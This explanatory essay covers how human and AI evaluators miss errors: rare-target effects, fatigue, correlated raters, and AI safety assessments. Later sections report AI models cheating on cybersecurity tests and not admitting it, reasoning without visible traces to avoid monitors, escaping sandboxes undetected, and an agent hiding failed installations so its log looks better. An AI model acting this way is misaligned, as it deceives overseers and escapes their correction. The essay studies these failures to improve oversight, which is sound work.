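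Shi and colleagues also removed questions that needed specialist knowledge. They say the interface doesn't suit judgements of coherence, tone or style, which depend on the whole text. Some participants found it distracting on simple questions, where the plain display was quicker. A false claim may be easier to notice when it stands alone, but the evaluator still has to know or find out that it is false.

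### When faults are rare

The planted-error studies put many faults in each paper, but most outputs of a good AI system have no serious fault, so its evaluators may approve hundreds in a row. Psychologists have studied a similar situation in baggage screening and cancer screening. They call an unnoticed target a "miss" and an objection to something harmless a "false alarm". In evaluating AI output, a miss is a false positive, because the evaluator accepts a faulty output, and a false alarm is a false negative.

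Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* that people search less accurately when targets are rare. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to the figures reported by Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Signal detection theory, a standard account of such decisions, explains how this can happen without any loss of skill. Suppose each output gives the evaluator an impression of faultiness, x. For sound outputs x varies around 0, and for faulty ones it varies around a higher value d′, in both cases following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The distance d′ is the evaluator's sensitivity. The evaluator flags an output when x is above a threshold t. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution,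 then

share of faulty outputs missed = Φ(t − d′)

share of sound outputs flagged = 1 − Φ(t).

Now let p be the share of outputs that are faulty. An output is more likely to be faulty than sound when p × e^(d′x − d′²/2) is greater than 1 − p. Solving for x gives the threshold that produces the fewest errors in total:

t = d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p) / d′.

With d′ = 2, the best threshold is 1 when half the outputs are faulty and 3.3 when 1% are. The table shows three thresholds applied to 1,000 outputs, 10 of which are faulty.

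| Threshold | Faulty outputs missed | Sound outputs flagged | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 159 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.3% | 28 |
| 3.3 | 90% | 0.05% | 9.5 |

An evaluator who wants to be right as often as possible should therefore use a threshold that misses nine of the ten faults. Approving everything unread would do almost as well, with ten errors. The threshold should be lower if misses are worse than false alarms. If a miss is k times as bad, the logarithm becomes ln((1 − p)/(kp)), and the best threshold returns to 1 when k is 99. Developers who judge their evaluators by the percentage of correct verdicts are in effect treating the two errors as equally bad (k = 1).

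Experiments support the idea that people move their thresholds. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rarer, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets showed no reliable change. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average may be too high. People may also stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing, so a reviewer might check fewer claims before approving.

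Expertise doesn't seem to remove the problem. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in one session, where half the cases had cancer. The miss rate for the same cancers was 30% in normal work and 12% in the later session, according to HealthManagement.org's *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*.

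People may miss very rare kinds of target even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An AI system can also have many kinds of fault, each much rarer than faults in general.

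Some misses in laboratory search tasks are slips. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, reduced misses of rare targets by letting people correct their last response. In later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, people given the same option still missed rare targets more often than common ones.

The evidence on rarity applies less directly to AI output than the evidence from peer review does. Participants in the rarity studies looked for things they could recognise on sight, such as a weapon or a tumour, whereas a reviewer of an AI-written report may not know what kind of fault to look for. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Evaluators of AI output often never find out, so laboratory figures may overstate the effect of rarity on them.

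Rarity can have the opposite effect when people sort items into categories without feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people widened a category as its members became rarer. As harmful replies become rarer, an evaluator might start to mark milder replies as harmful.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that forcing people to wait before answering did not eliminate the low-prevalence effect, and that showing them which parts of an image they had not yet looked at did not reduce it. Forcing an evaluator to keep a page open for five minutes may be no more useful.

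Becker and colleagues had more success with planted targets. Participants searched 250 displays, 10% of which contained the letter T, and the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T. After each extra display, the software showed where the T was. Participants then found more of the real targets, with no significant rise in false alarms. When the researchers used two targets, T and O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra displays. Developers could mix outputs with known faults into an evaluator's work in the same way, but this would probably help only with faults that resemble the planted ones.

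An experiment on visual search suggests that paying evaluators extra for each serious fault they find might help. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people detected rare targets better when rewards differed between targets than when all rewards were equal. When reward and frequency favoured different targets, frequency had the stronger influence. But a bonus with no penalty for false alarms would encourage evaluators to flag too much. Kunar and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they falsely told participants that they were missing about 40% of cancers. The participants missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms, and were no better at distinguishing images with cancer from those without.

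### Long sessions

Attention may also decline during a session. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked Royal Air Force observers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of the research since then, reports that a break or feedback on performance reduced the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Researchers still disagree about whether observers become less sensitive, become more reluctant to report a signal, or stop watching for a while.

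Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, found no such decline in real screening. They studied 360 experts who read mammograms from more than a million women and chose when to take breaks. The share of cancers they detected didn't fall across 200 consecutive cases. The share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because of fewer false alarms, and the average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55.

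People who rate AI outputs at their own pace are more like the mammogram readers than Mackworth's clock watchers. Someone who watches an AI agent's actions as they happen is closer to the clock watchers, so there is more reason to limit the length of their shifts. Periodic feedback may also help. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (2026), people who received it during an 18-minute task lost less than half as much sensitivity as those who did not. Feedback after every item seems to make people more reluctant to report rare targets, so occasional summaries seem safer.

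Despite the mammogram result, some self-paced evaluators may still do worse after hours of work. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the experts raised their threshold for calling a woman back as the session went on. The experts had started out very cautious, so the change removed many false alarms without a measurable loss of detection. In a Norwegian screening programme that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss, false alarms fell by 19% over the first 100 cases, but the number of cancers detected fell by 5%. An evaluator of AI output who begins the day by flagging only obvious faults would be more likely to miss real faults if their threshold rose in the same way.

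## How errors add up across steps, raters and bodies of evidence

An evaluator who catches nine faults in ten is doing well, but a long piece of work gives them many chances to miss one. Take a piece of work with n steps, each of which has a probability q of containing a fault, and an evaluator who misses any given fault with probability m. A step then contains an undetected fault with probability q × m. If the steps are independent, the chance that none of them does is (1 − qm)^n, so

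P(at least one undetected fault) = 1 − (1 − qm)^n.

The table shows the result for a fault rate of 2% per step (q = 0.02).

| Share of faults missed (m) | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 33.0% |
| 0.5 | 39.5% | 86.6% |
| 1 (no review) | 63.6% | 98.2% |

These numbers are illustrative, but a miss rate of 0.5 isn't especially pessimistic for long technical texts. The journal reviewers in the *BMJ* trial missed about 70% of the major errors in each paper.

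The result changes a lot if faults cluster in a few reports. The average fault rate would still be 2% if one report in ten rested on a misunderstanding that caused faults in a fifth of its steps, and the other nine had no faults. With m at 0.5 and 50 steps, about 10% of reports would contain an undetected fault, instead of 39.5%. The evaluator would also find at least one fault in nearly every bad report, and could send it back. But an evaluator who shared the author's misunderstanding would find nothing wrong, and would approve each bad report with about ten faults in it.

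Later steps can expose earlier faults, as when a program crashes because of a mistake in a function written much earlier. If later work exposes a share r of the faults that the evaluator missed, m(1 − r) replaces m in the formula. With m at 0.5 and r at 0.8, the chance of an undetected fault in 50 steps falls from 39.5% to 9.5%. Later steps can also build on a fault without exposing it, so a single wrong unit conversion early in a calculation can make the final answer useless.

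A second evaluator may help too. If two evaluators each miss half the faults independently, a quarter of the faults get past both, and the chance that at least one goes undetected in 50 steps falls from 39.5% to 22%. If they miss the same half, the chance stays at 39.5%.

### Bias and noise

The same distinction applies when several people rate one output. Each rating can be written as the true value, plus an error b that all the evaluators share, plus an individual error that is zero on average. If the individual errors are independent, the average of n ratings has

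mean squared error = b² + variance / n,

where the variance is that of the individual errors. Averaging shrinks the individual errors because they partly cancel, but it leaves the bias b untouched.

For example, evaluators might overrate confident answers by 1 point on a ten-point scale, and their individual errors might have a variance of 4. The mean squared error of their average rating is then 5 with one evaluator, 1.8 with five and 1.04 with a hundred, and it never falls below 1.

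Shared errors usually vary from one output to the next. Raters may overrate confident answers and underrate hesitant ones, so their average bias over a whole dataset is close to zero even though they are wrong about the same outputs. Their errors then have a correlation ρ, and the variance of the average across n raters is (variance / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ). As *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows for votes, this approaches ρ × variance rather than zero as n grows.

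Researchers often express the loss as an effective number of raters:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If voters' errors have a correlation of ρ, the share voting for an answer is never more stable than it would be with 1/ρ independent voters, however many people vote. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example of a thousand voters whose errors have a correlation of 0.1. Their vote share is only about as stable as that of ten independent voters.

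### Majority votes in theory and practice

If five evaluators are each right 75% of the time and err independently, the probability that at least three of them are right is

10 × 0.75³ × 0.25² + 5 × 0.75⁴ × 0.25 + 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.90.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people recruited online check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini, as part of a larger study of AI assistance. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote, with an average of 5.32 ratings per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time. (An appendix gives 84.7% for what appears to be the same vote.) In a later round with more practised raters and 3.61 ratings per sentence, voting raised accuracy from 82.7% to 85.8%. If their errors were independent, three raters with an accuracy of 82.7% would reach 92% by majority vote.

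Shared errors are one possible cause of the shortfall. Raters who use the same search engine may find the same misleading page.

Voting also helps less when some sentences are harder to judge than others. Suppose raters are right 90% of the time on half the sentences and 60% of the time on the other half. Their average accuracy is 75%, but a majority vote of five raters would be right on 99% of the easy sentences and 68% of the hard ones, or 84% overall. On sentences that mislead most people, voting makes the result worse.

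The scoring rules matter as well. Four independent raters, each 75% accurate, would split evenly on 21% of sentences. Jain and colleagues counted every tie as a verdict of "Inaccurate", which is an error whenever the sentence is accurate. They also marked raters wrong for saying they couldn't confidently assess a sentence. The gold labels came from a majority of three specially trained raters, who could also have made mistakes. The published figures don't show how much each of these causes contributed.

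A majority vote can be wrong more often than the average evaluator. Suppose that exactly two of three evaluators are wrong on 60% of items, with each pair wrong equally often, and that all three are right on the rest. Each evaluator is then wrong on 40% of items, but the majority is wrong on 60%. According to *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a majority's error rate is at most twice the average error rate of its members.

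### Panels of AI raters

Researchers can measure shared errors more easily when the raters are AI systems, because every model can rate every item. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models classified each pair by whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The study treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer.

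The majority vote of the nine-model panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. A majority vote of nine independent raters with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong together on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent raters.

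This experiment also helps to separate shared errors from unequal difficulty. Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much people disagreed about them, and these differences explained only 6.8% of the gap between 72% and 94%. With ten groups, they explained 13.5%. But human disagreement may be a poor guide to what is difficult for a model, so difficulty could explain more of the gap than this.

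Kohli estimates that panels of ten people are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent raters, against 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models across three datasets. The method favours people because the human figure comes from labels drawn at random from the 100 collected for each item, and the majority of those same labels counted as correct. A misconception shared by most people would therefore have counted as correct.

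More accurate raters do not necessarily make more independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that three leading models from different companies each chose the better of two answers 91–93% of the time, but made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent raters would have. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, compared with about 98% if their errors had been independent. Adding weaker models made the panel's errors more varied but lowered its members' average accuracy. A mixed panel of eleven was equivalent to more independent raters than the three leading models were, but its majority vote was right less often, at 91.5%.

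Shared errors can also affect the choice between two systems. Hossain and colleagues had ten AI raters each vote on 100 pairs of answers, for a total of 1,000 votes. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system's answers were significantly better when every vote counted as independent evidence, but not when each pair counted once.

### When repeated approval stops being evidence

Some developers ask one reviewer after another whether an existing label is right, and accept it after enough approvals. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) prove in *JABER* that someone who treats the approvals as independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. For example, the reviewers may all approve it because the preferred answer is longer or appears first on the screen.

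Suppose that 80% of labels are correct, 10% are wrong in an ordinary way and 10% are wrong in a way that appeals to reviewers. Reviewers approve correct labels and appealing wrong ones 90% of the time, and ordinary wrong ones 10% of the time. On average they approve half of all wrong labels, so an approval raises the odds that a label is correct by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. If each of ten approvals were treated as independent evidence, the odds would seem to rise from 4:1 to about 1,400:1, a 99.9% chance that the label is correct. But appealing wrong labels pass review as often as correct ones, so ten approvals filter out almost all the ordinary wrong labels without making the appealing ones any less common relative to correct ones. The true odds are 8:1, an 89% chance, and further approvals won't change them.

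Yang and colleagues show that asking someone to produce a new label, instead of checking the existing one, can resolve the ambiguity, but only if the new label is less subject to the same bias. In their experiments, tracking correctness and bias together reduced the combined loss from errors and checking by an average of 4.65% compared with tracking them separately.

### Weighting raters by reliability

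Another approach is to give more weight to better evaluators. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) do this with a method called RGPO, which builds on Dawid and Skene's 1979 statistical model and needs no gold labels.

For each evaluator j, RGPO estimates C_j(t, k), the probability that this person answers k when the true preference is t. It then alternates between two calculations. Given the current estimates, the probability that t is the true preference in a comparison is proportional to

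π_t × C_1(t, y_1) × C_2(t, y_2) × …,

where y_j is evaluator j's answer and π_t is the overall share of comparisons with true preference t. These probabilities then serve as provisional labels for estimating each evaluator's error rates again. The process repeats until the estimates settle.

The method can overrule a majority. If one evaluator who is right 90% of the time prefers answer A, and two who are right 60% of the time prefer answer B, the weights are 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 for A and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 for B. If A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand, A now has an 80% probability of being the better answer.

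RGPO also gives contested comparisons less influence on training. With equally reliable evaluators and the standard scaling, a 5–0 vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 vote gets 0.51. Huang and colleagues combined RGPO with direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and tested it on a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 people. On a set of difficult user queries, one model's win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, while a second model's fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

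Weighting works best when evaluators differ in quality or in the kind of mistake they make. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated panels of three drawn from twelve annotators, who missed true matches more often than they accepted false ones. Majority voting and a single reliability weight per person both gave 79.4% accuracy. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates a separate error rate per person for each type of item, gave 88.1%.

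But these methods can't detect an error that most evaluators share. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains that the Dawid–Skene model's key assumption is that evaluators' answers are independent once the true label is fixed. Consider three judges who check 100 proofs, 20 of which use the invalid two-divisor step. Two of them believe that the step is valid, and the third knows it isn't. If they make no other mistakes, the first two agree on all 100 proofs and the third disagrees with them on 20. The model will estimate that the first two are always right and the third is right only 80% of the time, so it will give the most competent judge the lowest weight.

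Comparing evaluators with a small set of trusted answers, as Hossain and colleagues recommend, would reveal the mistake. Weighting the evaluators better may still not correct it, because no set of weights will produce the right answer if every rater makes the same error. When Kohli weighted the nine models by their measured accuracy against the gold labels, the panel improved by only 0.2 percentage points.

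### From sound results to an unsound safety assessment

Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that correlated errors could mislead a developer about whether an AI system is safe to deploy. They consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research on making their successors safe. At each stage, people or agents combine the results into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next system is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). The argument assumes that the agents are not sabotaging the research.

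Because researchers can't safely put a powerful system in a position to cause serious harm and see what it does, they rely on indirect evidence. Someone must judge how relevant each result is to the system's behaviour in use, and then how strong the evidence is as a whole. Bowkis and colleagues expect human judgement to be systematically flawed on both tasks.

An assessment based on several papers can fail because reviewers missed an error in one of them. It can also fail when every paper is correct and states its uncertainty accurately. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that a new system isn't scheming. If the results are independent, the risk looks very low, but if all ten depend on the same theory of how AI agents behave and that theory is wrong, they may all be misleading.

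Suppose we give two tests to a system that has a 20% chance of being unsafe. Each test always passes a safe system and passes an unsafe one 20% of the time. If ρ is the correlation between the two results for unsafe systems, the probability that an unsafe system passes both is 0.2² + ρ × 0.2 × 0.8.

| Correlation ρ | Unsafe system passes both tests | Chance that a system is unsafe after passing both |
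|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 2.9% |
| 1 | 20% | 4.8% |

With a correlation of 1, the second test adds nothing to the first. Both tests have the stated miss rate of 20% in every row, so checking each test separately would not reveal the correlation.

The error from assuming independence grows with the number of tests. If ten such tests were independent, passing them all would reduce the chance that the system is unsafe to about 1 in 39 million. But suppose a shared assumption fails for 5% of unsafe systems, causing all ten tests to miss the danger. If the tests are otherwise independent and each still misses 20% of unsafe systems overall, a system that passes all ten has about a 1 in 80 chance of being unsafe. The correlation between any two tests in this example is only 0.21, about the same as the average that Hossain and colleagues measured among ten AI raters.

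Errors in different papers can be correlated because the agents may share weights, training data and reward models, because the human reviewers have common biases, or because the work relies on shared methods and concepts. Comparing papers in pairs won't reveal every correlation. For example, if two people each toss a fair coin and a third records whether the tosses match, any two of the three results are independent, but together they determine the third. Correlations can also change suddenly. If a new system learned to influence its own training, every paper that had ruled this out could become unreliable at the same time.

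One remedy is to base the assessment on a few key papers, which makes the correlations easier to examine. But if an agent selects the papers, the assessment depends on that agent's judgement. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A second agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from them, and its success would show how much information the new studies preserved. Engineers who assess the safety of other complex systems have proposed mapping dependencies as a network of probabilities, which helps with the dependencies that someone has thought of.

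The arithmetic supports the argument that ignoring correlations can produce overconfidence. The paper doesn't measure correlations between real safety results, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown. The experiments with AI raters show that models from different companies often make the same mistakes, but those experiments used short questions with known answers.

### Why errors in AI-generated research may be harder to find

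Human researchers also share assumptions and make mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect errors to be harder to spot in AI-generated research.

- Developers train AI systems to win human approval, so the errors that remain tend to be ones that reviewers miss.
- Agents may make mistakes that no person would make, and reviewers may not think to look for them. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file named "scheming_test.py", which would reveal its purpose to the system under test.
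- Agents share weights, training methods and data, so their results may be more correlated than those of different human researchers.
- Agents can produce far more research. A larger body of evidence can hide more complicated correlations, and reviewers have less time for each paper.
- Safety arguments for very capable systems may use concepts or patterns that people can't follow, and then reviewers can't identify the errors at all.

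The argument about volume needs the fewest assumptions, since reviewers with more papers and less time for each will miss more faults unless agents make fewer of them. The measured correlations between AI raters partly support the point about shared training, though they don't show that AI researchers would be more correlated than human ones. The point about unfamiliar mistakes is less certain, because some will be easy to correct once a reviewer has seen one. A reviewer could add file names to a checklist, for example. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many errors in current AI research are still relatively easy to catch. The last argument depends on what future safety arguments look like.

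### Whether iteration would correct the errors

Science has often recovered from bad collective judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether. The Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea. Safety research might correct itself in the same way.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, gives a version of this reply. Much experimental safety research resembles normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. Carlsmith is therefore more optimistic about checking this kind of work, but thinks some other forms of safety research may be especially hard to evaluate.

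Bowkis and colleagues agree that iteration has corrected many scientific errors, but point out that it works better in fields such as physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, than in fields such as psychology. Their main objection is that correction may come too late. An overconfident assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system, whose behaviour could be the first sign of the error.

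Iteration worked for OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, which the company began withdrawing three days after release. Iteration would not have helped if the system had done irreversible harm in those three days or had prevented OpenAI from withdrawing it.

In the formula for long pieces of work, r should include only the faults that later work exposes before the decision to deploy. That share could be high for coding errors in an experiment, which another team may find by repeating the experiment. It could be close to zero for a belief that methods tested on weaker systems will also work on a much more capable one. Researchers can repeat those tests many times and correct many mistakes, but every result will still depend on that belief.

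## Judging from partial observations

The evaluators discussed so far could see the whole output, even if they lacked the time or knowledge to judge it. Someone who checks the work of an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by running commands and using software tools, usually sees less. The agent may take hundreds of steps, but the evaluator gets only a final report, a code change or a summary, and sometimes the reasoning the agent wrote down along the way.

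### What reviewers of AI agents see

In June 2026, researchers at the University of Oxford and the non-profit SaferAI analysed how AI companies oversee agents that write the companies' own code. They modelled a typical developer on public disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and examined it with safety methods from aviation, nuclear power and chemical plants. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*, an agent submits code for review with its own account of what it did and why. Reviewers who read this account tend to accept the agent's stated intentions, which makes their review less independent.

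Companies also use AI systems to monitor coding agents. OpenAI's monitor covers about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and reviews it about 30 minutes later. At Anthropic, people review roughly thirty summaries a week at the end of a layered pipeline. A warning may therefore arrive after someone has merged the code. Reviewers judge new code against the existing code and tests, and agents write a growing share of both. If agents consistently miss a type of error, the tests they write can miss it too. The analysis relies on public descriptions of how oversight should work, so it identifies ways review can fail but doesn't measure how often they occur.

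An agent's account of its own work can be wrong or incomplete. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each, and all five cheated, for example by looking up answers online or working around network restrictions. When researchers asked about the cheating, the models both described it and called it wrong less than half the time (Help Net Security, *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*, 2026). AISI doesn't think the models were trying to deceive anyone.

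Many models write out their reasoning as they work, and this reasoning trace can reveal things that the final report leaves out. The trace contributes to a system's "monitorability", which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell what the system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. An earlier OpenAI study, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that most leading models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer traces generally made them easier to monitor.

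Many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are now weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) that AISI summarises in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). One test measured how hard a problem a model can solve without writing down any working, and so without leaving reasoning in its trace for a monitor to read. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

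Newer models are also better at omitting specified content from their traces when researchers instruct them to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figures for how often models omit content from their traces in ordinary use.

In another AISI test, agents tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor read only their actions. Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. These figures come from the weakest sandbox and a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

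Researchers at OpenAI expect chain-of-thought traces to become less useful for monitoring. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) finds that models that are better at predicting text also reason better without writing anything down, and that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it writes. Both abilities are imperfect indicators of monitorability.

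Reading a full trace doesn't always help a monitor catch violations. In a simulated security test, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the violations by GPT-6 Astra when it read a log of the actions, and 51% when it also read the full trace, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of cases or explain the increase. In other experiments, reading the trace helped monitors catch problems they missed when they saw only the actions.

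Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call an agent's description of its own checks "a narrative of due diligence rather than evidence". They asked five AI overseers to accept or reject restaurant recommendations that came with such descriptions. Some descriptions falsely claimed that the assistant had verified the requirement that its recommendation broke. The overseers still caught at least 99% of the errors, because a customer review that exposed the error was always on the screen. Longer descriptions led some overseers to reject more correct recommendations, with the share rising from 58% to 96% in the worst case. The experiment did not test human overseers or errors whose evidence was not on the screen.

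### From trajectories to beliefs

Lang and colleagues built a mathematical model of what happens when the evidence is out of sight. An agent follows a policy π, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Running the policy produces a trajectory s, and the return G(s) is the sum of the rewards for the states along the way. The policy's true value is its average return:

J(π) = average of G(s) over the trajectories that π produces.

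The agent can see the full state s of its environment, but the evaluator sees only an observation o = O(s). The observation function O is deterministic, so a given trajectory always produces the same observation. Different trajectories can produce the same observation, a condition called partial observability. For example, if a program doesn't appear in a log, the agent may never have tried to install it, or the installation may have failed and the agent discarded the error message.

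The evaluator forms a belief B(s | o), the probability that trajectory s occurred given observation o. The model allows any belief, accurate or not, as long as the probabilities add up to 1. The evaluator then values the observation at the average return under this belief:

V(o) = sum over all trajectories s of B(s | o) × G(s).

If never trying is worth 1 and a hidden failure is worth −5, an evaluator who considers the two equally likely gives the silent log a value of −2.

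Finally, the evaluator compares two observations. The probability of preferring o to o′ is

P(o ≻ o′) = σ(β × (V(o) − V(o′))).

This is the standard choice formula with the evaluator's estimates replacing the true returns. The evaluator knows what they want and chooses sensibly, with some noise, given their beliefs.

### Why training rewards appearances

Ordinary RLHF treats the evaluator as someone who saw both trajectories in full. It looks for a return function Ĝ that explains the choices. With unlimited comparisons, the predicted choice probabilities match the actual ones for every pair of trajectories s and s′:

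σ(β × (Ĝ(s) − Ĝ(s′))) = σ(β × (V(O(s)) − V(O(s′)))).

As before, each probability corresponds to exactly one difference in value, so Ĝ(s) equals V(O(s)) plus a constant that can be ignored. Lang and colleagues call V(O(s)) the observation return, G_obs(s).

The reinforcement learning stage therefore maximises

J_obs(π) = average of G_obs(s) over the trajectories that π produces.

J measures how good the behaviour is by the evaluator's own standards, and J_obs measures how good it looks to the evaluator. Direct preference optimization leads to the same result because it also fits the evaluator's choices.

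### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The evaluator can overestimate or underestimate a trajectory. The two errors are

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)) for overestimation

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)) for underestimation.

An evaluator who values the silent log at −2 overestimates by 3 if it came from the hidden failure, which is worth −5, and underestimates by 3 if it came from the agent that never tried, which is worth 1. Ē⁺(π) is the average overestimate and Ē⁻(π) the average underestimate over the trajectories that policy π produces.

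Lang and colleagues use the averages to define two faults, each relative to a reference policy π_ref:

- Deceptive inflation: Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref). The policy looks better and the evaluator overestimates it more.
- Overjustification: Ē⁻(π) < Ē⁻(π_ref) and J(π) < J(π_ref). The evaluator underestimates the policy less, but its true value is lower.

The definition of deceptive inflation follows an account of deception as systematically causing false beliefs for some purpose other than the truth. Here that purpose is a higher score, and the definition does not require any intention to deceive.

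Overjustification is named after an effect in psychology in which people come to depend on an outside reward to keep working. Giving an evaluator better information can be a fault when it uses up time needed for other work. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour each week. The student could cover last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest to plan. If the student spends the whole hour on last week's work, the adviser is better informed about it, but they have no time to discuss what to do next.

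Their main result, Theorem 4.5, connects these faults to RLHF when observations are deterministic. Suppose policy π* is best by J but not by J_obs, and policy π_obs is best by J_obs but not by J. Then, relative to π*, π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof is short. For any trajectory, at least one of the two errors is zero, so E⁺(s) − E⁻(s) is simply G_obs(s) − G(s). Averaging over a policy's trajectories gives

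Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π).

By assumption, π_obs looks better than π* but is worse. The right side of the equation, the gap between how good a policy looks and how good it is, is therefore larger for π_obs than for π*. The left side must be larger too, so π_obs must have a higher Ē⁺, a lower Ē⁻, or both. If Ē⁺ is higher, π_obs meets the definition of deceptive inflation, because it also looks better. If Ē⁻ is lower, π_obs meets the definition of overjustification, because its true value is also lower.

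This last argument would work for any learned score that differs from the true return for any reason. The earlier step, which shows that RLHF learns the evaluator's estimate, is more important. The theorem also doesn't show that RLHF must choose a bad policy, or how much value is lost if it does.

Overestimation alone doesn't prove bad behaviour. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which training selects the best available action even though it looks better than it is. In another case, evaluators can't tell the best action from a disastrous one, so training selects a poor action that looks worse than it is.

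### An agent that hides failed installations

In the first worked example, an agent has to install drivers for an Nvidia graphics card and then CUDA, software that lets programs run calculations on the card. The evaluator sees only a log. Installing the drivers is worth 1 and always succeeds. Installing CUDA is worth 10 and succeeds with probability p. A failure is worth −5 if it appears in the log and −5 − r if the agent hides it, where r is how much worse the evaluator considers a hidden failure.

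Once the drivers are installed, the agent can stop, try to install CUDA with normal logging, or try to install it with a command that discards error messages. A successful CUDA installation appears in the log with either command. If the agent stops or hides a failure, the log shows that the drivers were installed and contains nothing about CUDA.

Let h be the probability that the evaluator, on seeing this silent log, gives to a hidden failure. Stopping has a return of 1, and a hidden failure has a return of 1 − 5 − r = −4 − r. The silent log therefore looks worth

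(1 − h) × 1 + h × (−4 − r) = 1 − h(5 + r).

A logged failure has a return of 1 − 5 = −4, and the evaluator values it correctly. Since both ways of installing CUDA succeed equally often, hiding errors scores higher whenever silence looks better than a logged failure:

1 − h(5 + r) > −4, which means h < 5 / (5 + r).

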